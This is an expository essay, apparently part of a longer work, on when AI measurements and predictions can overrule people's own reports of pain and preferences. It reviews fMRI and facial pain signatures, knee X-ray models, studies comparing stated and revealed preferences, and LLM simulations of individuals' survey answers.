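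The psychologist Russell Hurlburt is more optimistic about experience sampling. In this method, people carry a beeper that sounds at random moments, note what they were experiencing just before it sounded, and later answer detailed questions about it. Hurlburt replies to sceptics that people generalise badly about their inner lives but can describe a single recent moment well if an interviewer questions them carefully. He and Schwitzgebel worked through one person's samples together and published the result in 2007. Afterwards Hurlburt remained optimistic and Schwitzgebel sceptical, and there was no independent record of the experiences to show who was right.

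Their disagreement matters less for severe pain than for subtler states. Schwitzgebel accepts that some features of experience are too obvious to miss. *Introspective Insecurity* argues that Schwitzgebel's case falls short and that some kinds of experience are more elusive than others. Being completely absorbed in a task, for instance, is hard to observe because turning attention to the absorption ends it. A strong pain usually demands attention and keeps it. (Psychologists have also shown that people are often wrong about why they chose something, but that is no reason to doubt that they can tell when their back hurts.)

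How the question is asked also matters. The philosopher Maja Spener distinguishes between deliberately attending to an experience, being passively aware of it, and recalling it later, and argues that each has its own strengths and weaknesses. An AI that needs to know about a patient's pain should therefore ask "How much does it hurt now?" every day rather than rely on "How bad has this month been?"

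### What brain scans can detect

*An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (Wager, Atlas and colleagues, 2013) introduced the best-known brain measure of pain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Wager and colleagues scanned 114 healthy volunteers in four experiments while applying heat to their forearms. They used the first 20 volunteers' pain ratings to train a model that turned a pattern of activity across the brain into a single number, then tested it on the others.

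| Comparison | Volunteers | Share of painful conditions detected | Share of other conditions recognised as not painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat and warmth, first experiment | 20 | 95% | 95% |
| Painful heat and warmth, second experiment | 33 | 93% | 93% |
| Painful heat and warmth, third experiment | 40 | 85% | 78% |
| Painful heat and a photo of an ex-partner, third experiment | 40 | 85% | 73% |
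| Painful heat and warmth before a painkiller, fourth experiment | 21 | 90% | 81% |

The volunteers in the third experiment still felt intensely rejected after a recent break-up, so the photo tested whether the signature could distinguish physical pain from heartache. In the fourth, the opioid remifentanil cut the signature's response by 53%, whether or not the volunteers knew they were receiving it. The model did better when it compared two scans of the same person and picked the one taken during greater pain. It was right every time in the first two experiments and for 93% of people when comparing heat with warmth in the third.

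Given these figures, the signature would still be a poor test of whether a patient is telling the truth. Suppose 1,000 patients say they are in pain and 900 of them are. With the third experiment's accuracy for heat and warmth, the scan would give a "no pain" result to 135 of the 900 who are in pain and 78 of the 100 who are not. So 135 of the 213 patients with that result, or 63%, would be in pain. Even with the second experiment's accuracy, the share would be 40%.

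Patients would probably be harder to classify than healthy volunteers. Wager and colleagues had not validated the signature for clinical pain and warned that it could not rule out pain with an unusual basis in the brain. They also had to reset its threshold when they changed scanners. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation on Pain* describes the signature as a marker for one component of pain, although the signature tracks felt pain more closely than it tracks the heat itself. Pauen cites later work by Woo and colleagues, who found that expecting pain or feeling in control changes how much something hurts in ways the signature misses, so a low reading doesn't necessarily mean little pain.

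Comparing pain between people is harder still. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, combined six sets of fMRI data from 1,046 people in China, the United States and South Korea. In one analysis, 399 people received laser pulses of the same energy, and their average pain ratings ranged from 0.8 to 9.9 out of 10. A model trained on 199 of them explained about 24% of the variation in ratings among the other 200. Adding sensory tests and questionnaires about traits such as fear of pain raised that to 36%.

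The earlier paper *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation* reports that differences in people's pain ratings did not match differences in their brain responses. Small samples may explain some of the conflict with later results. When Zhang and colleagues trained their model on 70 people or fewer, it did worse than predicting the average rating for everyone. Their model worked on patients with lasting nerve pain after shingles, a group for which the older signature failed.

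The 64% that the best model left unexplained could include noise in the scans, differences in how people use the scale, and real differences in pain that the scans missed. When one patient gives a high rating but has a low reading, a doctor cannot tell from the model which of these is responsible, so the gap does not prove that the patient is exaggerating.

### Faces and newer recordings

AI can also look for pain in a person's face, using cameras that are much cheaper than scanners. The review *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* describes a 2020 model that was 90% accurate at grading pain from facial images. A 2022 model was 73.2% accurate at what sounds like an easier task, telling no pain from the strongest heat pain in a standard set of recordings. According to the review, these recordings show genuine reactions to heat rather than acted ones.

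Facial expressions and brain scans also seem to capture different aspects of pain. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* found that existing brain signatures of pain could not predict volunteers' facial expressions, so the researchers had to train a new one. A system that reads faces and one that reads brain scans may therefore disagree about a patient's pain even when both are working properly.

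In 2026 researchers were still building tools for measuring pain around patients' own accounts. *Real-Time Estimation of Numerical Rating Scale (NRS) Scores* describes an attempt to estimate a patient's pain rating from their face, mainly for cancer patients who struggle to give one. Cummings, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting pain location from resting-state brain fMRI*, matched brain activity in 275 people with chronic low back pain to symptom maps the patients had drawn by hand. Liu, Quigg and colleagues (2026), in *Stable insular spectral patterns underlie dynamic pain encoding in chronic neuropathic pain*, recorded from inside the brains of six people with chronic nerve pain, for 34 days in total. Electrodes may give a much clearer signal than a scanner, but six people are too few to set a threshold for other people.

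The case for automated pain detection is strongest for patients who cannot report pain at all, for example because of dementia or sedation. *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, which presents a tool for patients waking from anaesthesia, calls self-report the gold standard where it is feasible and warns that staff may systematically underestimate pain. When a patient cannot report, the tool has no report to overrule and only has to improve on a nurse's guess, which is much easier than improving on self-report.

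### When a knee score outweighed the patient

Doctors have long graded knee arthritis from X-rays with a fixed scoring scheme, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Black patients in the United States report considerably more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Doctors developed the grade decades ago among white British patients, so it may have missed physical causes of pain in other people. Researchers, however, had tended to look for the cause of the difference outside the knee, for example in stress.

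A team of American researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays from 2,877 patients to predict how much pain the patients reported, rather than the grade a doctor would give. They then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from another 1,295 patients. Black patients' scores on a standard knee-pain questionnaire were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The traditional grade accounted for 9% of that gap and the network's score for 43%. Much of the pain that the grade left unexplained was therefore visible in the X-rays.

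Patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery. Black patients' odds of having knee surgery were 0.78 times those of other patients, while their odds of taking opioids were 2.17 times as high. The researchers simulated a rule that offers surgery only to patients with both severe pain and severe damage. Under that rule, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified when the grade was used to measure damage, and 22% qualified when the network was used. The researchers couldn't see why surgeons made each decision, so nobody knows how many patients missed an operation because of their grade. Still, a patient with severe pain and a low grade was reporting something real that the scoring scheme couldn't record.

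The network was better than the grade because it learned from patients' reports, which fits the calibration argument. It also mattered which patients those reports came from. When the training data included no Black patients, the network explained only 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with about 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but more diverse groups. Even the full network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, against 10% for the grade, so a low score from it doesn't justify telling a patient that their knee doesn't hurt.

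### A rule for overruling a report

A measurement may overrule a person's sincere report of a present experience if it passes all four of these tests:

1. **It works for people like this one.** Researchers have checked it against reports from similar people with the same kind of experience, and when it contradicts a report, the report is more likely to be wrong than the measurement.
2. **The person has had another chance to answer.** Someone has asked again about the present moment, in different words, and checked what the person means by them.
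3. **Other evidence agrees.** The person's behaviour or a different kind of test supports the measurement, so the case doesn't rest on one machine.
4. **Someone can explain the mistake.** There is a known way for a report like this to go wrong, and signs that it has happened here.

The clinicians' judgment that people with Anton's syndrome cannot see the room passes the tests. Current brain scans fail the first test for ordinary clinical pain, so if a patient rates their pain at seven and the scan indicates three, clinicians should still treat it as a seven. The mismatch is a reason to ask again, and perhaps to look for a cause that the scan misses. If a measurement contradicts many patients in the same way, the hospital should suspect that the measurement is wrong.

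Judging whether a person is lying about their pain requires a different test. A message to a friend admitting that the pain is invented is better evidence of lying than any brain scan available today. A scan result that conflicts with the patient's report is weak evidence of lying, since the scan in the example above wrongly cleared 135 patients.

The standard of evidence should also depend on what the hospital will do with the result. If a patient denies pain but a monitor suggests it, a nurse can easily check again. Using a monitor to refuse pain relief to someone who asks for it requires much stronger evidence, because a mistake could leave that person in agony. Even a measurement that passes every test establishes only what the patient feels, and a patient found to be in more pain than they reported can still refuse the painkiller.

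## Eliciting preferences: asking people and watching what they choose

A surgeon can know how much a woman's back hurts without knowing whether she wants the operation. If the surgeon asks her, her answer is her stated preference. What her past choices suggest she wants is her revealed preference. The two may conflict. She may say she would do anything to be rid of the pain, even though she gave up her physiotherapy exercises after two weeks.

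Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants by asking them questions, watching what they choose or having a conversation with them. The best method depends partly on how people come to know their own preferences, and philosophers disagree about that.

### How people know what they want

A strong pain is hard to miss, but people can want something without feeling anything at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wanting lemonade is partly a disposition to go to the fridge when you believe it contains lemonade, and to feel happy at the prospect of drinking some. Nobody can observe a disposition just by looking inward.

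The philosopher Krista Lawlor holds that people have to interpret themselves. In her example, a woman named Katherine is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" run through her head. They might express a real longing for another child or only an idle daydream. Katherine imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she does want one. Some psychological research supports Katherine's method, suggesting that people can detect unconscious motives by vividly imagining a situation and noticing how it would make them feel.

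On this account Katherine has evidence that nobody else has, but her conclusion is an inference, and an AI system might be better at inference than she is. If she told the system her thoughts and reactions every evening for a month, it might detect that the longing came only on days when she had been looking at old photographs. Her authority would then rest mostly on having the evidence, and each report would give the system some of it. The philosopher Richard Moran objects that people who need to interpret themselves are alienated from their own attitudes. That may be true of some attitudes, but Katherine's uncertainty seems ordinary.

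Other philosophers think people answer such questions by considering the world rather than their own minds. Gareth Evans pointed out that if you ask someone whether they believe there will be a third world war, they think about world politics. Katherine could likewise think about what having another child would involve, such as broken nights, the cost, and a brother or sister for her son. If having one seems good, she can conclude that she wants it. Alex Byrne extends this method to all mental states, but several critics doubt that it works for desires. A smoker can crave a cigarette while seeing nothing good in it. Most people can also see good in dentistry without wanting to be dentists.

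Looking outward can also change the answer. If at breakfast Katherine doesn't want another child, but an hour's reflection changes her mind, an interviewer who asks at ten learns her new preference and not her earlier one. Her considered answer is usually more useful, though whoever gives her things to think about can influence it.

Moran and others, known as agentialists, say that some attitudes are commitments people make rather than facts they discover about themselves. They mainly mean beliefs and intentions, which people form for reasons and are responsible for. Akeel Bilgrami adds that people with a commitment must be prepared to criticise themselves for failing to live up to it. Victoria McGeer applies a similar idea to ordinary wants. For McGeer, saying "I want to go to the beach" commits you to going when you get the chance, or to telling people that you have changed your mind. On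 this view, people can predict their own behaviour well because they can make the predictions come true.

But controlling something isn't the same as knowing it. Your belief about where your dog is counts as knowledge only if it depends on where the dog is, so agentialists have to explain how a commitment could count as knowledge when the person decides what to commit to. People also break sincere commitments, and the woman with back pain may have been sincere about doing her exercises.

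These accounts probably fit different kinds of want, and each suggests a different way to ask. To find out whether someone would enjoy something, an interviewer should get them to imagine or try a concrete case and ask how it felt. If the answer depends on facts about an option, the interviewer should supply those facts and ask about the option. If the person has to make up their mind, the interviewer should ask for a decision and allow time for it. An AI with enough data might learn to predict people's enjoyment better than they can, but it can't detect a decision they haven't made.

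### Where people's answers go wrong

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that people routinely misidentify the causes of their own choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts one study in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choice by differences in quality that didn't exist, and nobody mentioned position.

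In 2002 Wilson narrowed the conclusion, writing that people do have privileged access to the cause of a response when the conscious self produces it, and that the 1977 argument "was wrong about such cases". Given the studies, an interviewer has good reason to distrust people's explanations of their preferences, such as "because the knit is finer", but much less reason to distrust the preferences themselves, such as "I prefer this pair".

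Even so, a preference that comes from the stockings' position doesn't help a buyer decide which pair to get. An interviewer can detect this by rearranging the pairs and asking again to see whether the preference changes.

People can also lose track of what they chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly swapped the faces, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In later experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

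Wu tested whether the same thing happens when people help train AI. Companies often train language models on human judgments about which of two answers is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Wu's experiment, 50 people compared pairs of AI answers and justified each choice on the next page. For four of each person's choices, that page showed the rejected answer and labelled it as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

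The result is weaker evidence about important choices. The participants had no personal stake in these texts, and they couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote their justifications. They agreed with the data set's labels only 56% of the time, so many pairs may have been close calls. Some of their justifications fitted the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered something about it. A patient who had refused surgery would surely notice if her name appeared on the operating list. But the experiments on moral attitudes show that the problem extends beyond trivial matters, and an AI that summarises a long conversation about someone's wishes could easily get a close call backwards without the person objecting.

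Designers may not notice either. Wu trained models to imitate people's judgments after reversing some of the labels. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop small enough to miss. With 30% reversed, the trained signal stayed largely intact if the reversed labels were the clearest preferences, but was almost destroyed if they were the close calls.

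### Comparing what people say with what they choose

If people are unreliable when they explain themselves, an AI might do better to watch what they choose. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested this with lotteries. Each of the 267 subjects analyzed chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received only a subject's choices, while another received only the instructions. Both then predicted the subject's choices in 13 new but similar pairs of lotteries.

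Subjects had a reason to write good instructions, because their bonus could depend on a choice the agent made for them. The researchers didn't mention that they would use the new choices to score the agents. Subjects who knew this might have stuck to their instructions to be consistent.

| What the AI knew about the subject | Share of later choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
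| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point gap between choices and instructions is less than half a question out of 13. But an agent that knew nothing about the subject was already right 65% of the time, so the instructions added six points and the choices added nine. Two choices that weren't easy were enough to match the instructions. In an easy choice, one lottery is plainly better or worth much more on average, so we learn little about a person from which one they pick.

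The problem was mostly in the instructions people wrote. Instructions that Claude wrote from a subject's choices worked about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own, and used the words "expected" and "value" seven times more often. Writing quality also mattered when AI wrote the instructions. GPT-5.4 matched 71% of choices using its own instructions and 74% using Claude's.

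Choices had the biggest advantage over instructions for people who didn't follow a simple rule. Suppose someone prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the standard economic theory of choice the preference shouldn't reverse, but many people's preferences do. A quarter of the subjects showed no such patterns, and for people like them the two agents did about equally well. Each additional pattern lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions but by only 2.6 for the one with choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more of these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

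People also differed widely around this average. The agent given choices did better for 46% of subjects, the agent given instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People couldn't tell which group they were in. When subjects had to pick one agent to act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. So an AI shouldn't assume that a person who says "just watch what I do" has chosen the method that suits them.

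Written descriptions have done much better in research on recommender systems, which suggest things like films and books. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared people's free-form descriptions of their tastes with records of what they had viewed or rated. When a user's history was short, predictions from the descriptions were substantially better than those from the usual method, which relies on people with similar histories. The descriptions remained competitive as histories grew. Combining descriptions with histories worked best.

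The two studies probably differ because there is more to learn about someone's taste in films than about their taste in lotteries. A lottery has only prizes and probabilities, and the later pairs closely resembled the earlier ones. A film catalogue may contain tens of thousands of titles that differ in many ways. Knowing two films that someone watched reveals little about which others they would like, while knowing that they "can't stand gore" rules out hundreds. The length of the history can't explain the difference, because just two choices worked as well as the instructions in the lottery experiment.

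What people write about may also matter. Ryu and Yanaka found in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) that reviews of particular items helped a language model predict ratings more than general descriptions of taste did. The lottery subjects had to write general instructions, which is probably the harder task. However, Tan, Zheng and colleagues found in *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?* (2025) that removing reviews doesn't necessarily make recommendations less accurate.

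All these comparisons are limited because they score a method by how well it predicts people's later choices or ratings. Someone might write "never gamble more than I can afford to lose" and then break that rule. The instruction would count as a failure in the lottery experiment, though the person may wish the AI had followed it. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), which lets users tell a recommender system what they want, gives the example of someone who asks for content that helps them learn about other perspectives, an interest their clicks may never have shown.

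An AI with both kinds of information has to decide what to do when they conflict. In the lottery experiment, Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of such conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A designer's choice of model therefore partly determines how these conflicts are resolved, even if the designer hasn't thought about them.

### Why choices alone cannot settle what someone wants

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that choices are often ambiguous because options typically differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Someone who buys the red car may like the colour, the price or the boot. An AI can often resolve the ambiguity by offering two cars that differ only in colour.

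But some ambiguity would remain no matter how many choices the AI saw. Suppose a guest always takes tea when you offer tea or coffee. The guest may like tea and choose sensibly, or may like coffee and perversely choose whatever they like least. The second explanation is absurd, but the guest's choices are no evidence against it, because such a guest would also take tea every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person using two functions. The reward function, *R*, gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner, *p*, which includes all the person's reasoning, habits and mistakes, turns those wants into behaviour, *p*(*R*). An observer has to work out both *p* and *R* from the behaviour.

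Any reward function fits the behaviour, because the planner might produce that behaviour whatever the person wants. The tea example corresponds to a second construction. Let −*p* be a planner that treats every want as its opposite, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If that planner is given the opposite wants, the two reversals cancel and the person behaves exactly as before, since (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*).

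More data or intelligence wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The mistake could also be serious. Whatever an AI does, there is some set of wants that fits everything it has observed and by which its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler theories would not rule out the perverse coffee-lover. They measure a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so the reversed theory is about as simple as the sensible one. One of the simplest theories is that a person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, which would mean that nobody ever makes a mistake. A realistic theory that includes forgetfulness and bias needs a longer program. This part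 of the argument is less rigorous than the rest, because program length depends on the programming language, and the argument applies only to languages that are "reasonable" in a sense nobody has defined exactly.

This shows that our reason for dismissing the idea that the guest is perverse comes from something other than the guest's behaviour, though it doesn't give us a reason to suspect perversity. Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing piece a normative assumption, and note that people seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

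An AI needs evidence of what people want besides their choices, because people sometimes choose badly by their own standards. The best candidate is what they say. Assuming that people usually choose what they want would resolve the tea case, but it would also lead the AI to trust the choice whenever it conflicts with what the person says. The AI would conclude that the woman who gave up her exercises didn't want a better back, and that a relapsing drinker didn't want to stop.

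But statements are behaviour too, and a sufficiently perverse coffee-lover would also say "I like tea". Statements help only if the AI assumes that people's sincere statements about what they want are usually true. First-person authority is such a presumption. An AI that adopts it can still doubt a particular statement, and may learn from many people's statements to predict what one person would say. But no AI, however capable, could establish the presumption by observing behaviour alone.

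### Helping people form a preference

Even sincere people can't state a preference they haven't formed. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a new hiker buying boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. Asking "What lug depth would you like?" is useless until the hiker learns that lug depth affects which ground is safe to walk on.

People need different kinds of help to state preferences about different features. A shopper can usually name a price limit when asked, but may need to see several necklines before knowing which one they like, and may need an explanation before they can care whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell. In a study of 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, everyone asked for examples or an explanation about at least one of ten features. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples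 and in 75% after an explanation. For every feature except gender, some people could answer directly while others needed help.

The study counted any written answer as a preference, so its count may include answers people wrote just to move on. It still shows that a list of questions is a poor way to interview people. In a related test with simulated shoppers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the shopper's preferences. When it had to help the shopper discover them in five turns of conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models did better than 56% in the conversations.

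The researchers chose the right item for each of these simulated shoppers in advance, but there may not yet be a right answer for the woman deciding about surgery. If an explanation of nerve damage leads her to refuse the operation, it may have revealed what she already wanted or helped her decide for the first time.

### A procedure for asking

For a decision like hers, an AI system or the person designing it could proceed as follows:

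1. Work out what kind of answer is needed. "Would you enjoy gardening again?" asks for a forecast of her feelings, while "Do you want the operation?" asks for a decision.
2. Give her what she needs in order to answer. Ask directly about things she already knows, show her examples of recoveries that went well and badly, and explain any risk she has never heard of.
3. Ask about concrete situations. She might imagine six weeks of being unable to lift her grandchild, and say how that would feel. Ask what she prefers before asking why, and don't discard the preference because the reason turns out to be wrong.
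4. Offer a few difficult choices that differ in one respect at a time, such as a little less pain for a little more risk. Easy choices waste her patience.
5. Put the result into words and let her correct it. Wojtowicz and colleagues developed a way to express in ordinary language what a model has inferred from people's choices, so that they can edit it.
6. If her words and her choices conflict, ask her about the conflict. She may have stopped the exercises because they hurt, which is quite different from not caring about recovery.
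7. Ask again another day, with the options in a different order and the questions in different words. Test-retest agreement, which is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again later, shows how much weight one answer can bear.

The descriptions an AI writes in the fifth step can sound sensible but be wrong. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) used language models to describe what another model seemed to rely on when it predicted people's judgments of jokes and other texts. One description that readers stressed was about missing punchlines, but it turned out to reflect missing data. A person might well accept such a description of their own taste. The AI should therefore ask the woman to say in her own words what she has chosen before it shows her its summary, because otherwise she may defend a choice she never made.

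Several signs suggest that the procedure has failed. Her answer may change when the order of the options is reversed, or she may approve every summary she reads, including two that contradict each other. She may state a preference about a risk but be unable to say what living with it would involve. An AI given her answers may predict her choices in new cases no better than one that knows nothing about her. In the lottery experiment, a match rate of 65% would have meant that the subject had told the AI nothing useful, even though 65% is better than a coin toss.

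Her confidence that the AI has understood her is a weak safeguard, since the lottery subjects were poor judges of which agent understood them better. A high accuracy score averaged over many patients is also a weak safeguard, because errors on close calls barely affect it. If her answer keeps changing after she has had the facts and enough time, the AI should record that she is undecided. If it gave her surgeon her most frequent answer instead, it would be reporting a preference she doesn't have.

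## Predicting a person's answer instead of asking

Asking a patient properly can take several conversations, and some patients can't manage even one. An AI that holds a patient's records, messages and past answers could predict what the patient would say and save everyone the time. How much people should rely on the prediction depends first on how often such predictions are right.

### How well AI predicts individuals

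Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 US adults by voice for about two hours each (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, 2024, revised 2026). In the interviews, participants told their life stories and gave their views on social issues. They also filled in surveys, took a personality test and played five economic games with real money at stake. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

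The researchers then gave Claude Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each participant and told it to answer as that person would. The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about subjects such as politics, religion and family. Claude never saw the person's answer to the question it had to predict.

| Source of the prediction | Share of answers matched |
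|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude, given a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Claude, given demographics such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Claude, given other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model trained on other participants' answers, given demographics | 62.2% |
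| The same smaller model, given the interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting from demographics worked only slightly better than giving everyone the most common answer, so demographics did little to tell people apart. The interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic predictions and the person's own consistency. Fine-tuning on other people's answers to the same questions closed more than three quarters of it.

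Dividing the machine's score by the person's own can give a misleadingly high figure. Claude gets 92% when given the interview and survey answers, but a program that gave everybody the most common answer would get 75%.

Claude did learn something about individuals. With demographics alone, its answers matched the person's 61% of the time and those of a simulation with no information about the person 75% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, it matched the person 73% of the time and the simulation 64%. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Most of the benefit came from surprisingly little of the interview, since Claude reached 67.1% accuracy with a random fifth of each transcript.

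None of this helped Claude predict choices in the economic games, in which people decide how much money to share, whether to trust a stranger and whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Claude's predictions stayed too close to the choices that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they act when money and reputation are at stake.

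Other models have also given more sensible answers than the people they imitated. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models that imitated particular people on 17 decision tasks. Average accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but on about half the tasks the models were no better than chance at predicting which people would give higher answers than others. In one scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but the reported refusal rates for five of the models were between 0.2% and 9.4%. A hospital that used those models to predict consent would expect almost everybody to agree. This weakness may be shrinking, because one newer model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of 16 known quirks of human judgment, while the others reproduced only 5 to 7.

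Results also vary by subject. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) measured a language model's knowledge by how much data on the specific question a statistical model would need to predict people equally well. That amount differed greatly from one economic variable to another. On moral choices, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that showing language models 20 of a person's earlier decisions barely improved their predictions of later ones. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time in one version of the task, so the decisions contained useful information that the language models failed to use. Good accuracy on political attitudes is therefore little evidence that an AI can predict whether someone would accept a ventilator.

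### Predicting a typical person

A machine can predict people quite well without distinguishing between them. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed Americans pairs of invented life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in income, length of life, work, family and much else. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, and its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

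Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same one about 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person more often than that, about 66% of the time when it answered at once and about 68% when it reasoned first. People were more consistent with their own earlier choices, repeating them 74% of the time when they saw the same pair again four weeks later.

A guesser can predict people's answers better than a random stranger's answers would, without learning anything about any individual. Suppose 71% of people choose the first story. Guessing "first" every time will be right for about 71% of people. Copying a randomly chosen stranger's answer will be right only 59% of the time (0.71² + 0.29²), because the stranger is sometimes in the minority.

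GPT-5.4 seems to have worked in much the same way. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. Its predictions did not improve meaningfully when they also gave it each person's age, gender, marital status, number of children and answers to eight questions on subjects such as risk, money and long life. They warn against concluding that language models know our preferences better than we do, and say their study can't establish whether a model reveals what a specific individual prefers.

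This kind of knowledge helps officials set speed limits, because they need to know how most people trade time against safety. But the woman with back pain may be in the minority, in which case a prediction based on the majority's answer would be wrong about her every time.

### When a machine matches people better than they match themselves

In these studies, no AI system matched people's original answers as often as the people themselves did when asked again. One may do so soon, and that result will be easy to misread.

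Suppose someone gives their settled answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, and the opposite answer the other 10% because they are tired or misread the question. If the slips are independent, two sittings agree when both produce the settled answer (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both produce a slip (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so test-retest agreement is 82%. A machine that always predicts the settled answer will match any one sitting 90% of the time.

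The machine scores eight points higher because slips can occur in both sittings when a person's answers are compared with each other, but in only one when the machine's prediction is compared with a single sitting. The person's answers still define the target, and the machine scores well only because it predicts the answer that this person usually gives. It may be able to show that today's "no" was a slip, much as a pain measure built from many ratings can show that one rating is off, but it can't show that the settled answer is wrong. Anyone who suspects a slip can also ask again. Under the same assumptions, the majority answer from three separate sittings is the settled one 97% of the time.

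Test-retest agreement alone isn't enough to tell how much more accurate a predictor could be. If people give their settled answer to a two-option question with probability *p*, two sittings agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and a perfect predictor beats that rate by (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*). The gap is zero when *p* is 1, because people always give their settled answer, and when *p* is 0.5, because they have no settled answer to predict. For example, if people answer half the questions in a survey with complete consistency and toss a coin for the rest, their test-retest agreement is 75%, and no machine could predict their answers with more than 75% accuracy.

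For the life stories, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people behaved as if they chose at random about 30% of the time. Half of those random choices would be for the story they preferred, so people picked it about 85% of the time. A perfect predictor of their settled preferences would therefore score about 85%, well above GPT-5.4's 68%.

People also contradict their earlier answers because they have changed their minds. If the woman wanted the operation in March but had decided against it by April, an AI that still predicts "yes" will match her March answer but get her current view wrong. Someone should ask her whether she changed her mind before treating the April answer as noise.

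A good predictor also differs from a good copy. Brunet (2026) argues in *Identity from the Outside* that a faithful copy of a person should reproduce all their possible responses in the right proportions. A copy of our 90% person would therefore say "no" one time in ten, and would match the person's answer at a given sitting only 82% of the time. A surgeon needs the patient's settled answer and a warning that the patient sometimes says the opposite.

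### People's forecasts of themselves

Predicting what someone will do or feel is different because later events can show who was right. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) cites a known weakness in people's predictions, the optimism bias, or the tendency to be too hopeful about oneself and one's future. In its tests, language models were as good as human raters at predicting how people described in short scenarios would behave in a health programme, though both were well short of matching what people really did. But the raters were predicting other people's behaviour. Direct comparisons of a machine's forecast with a person's forecast of their own behaviour or feelings seem to be rare, so there is little evidence yet for the popular idea that AI knows what you will do better than you do.

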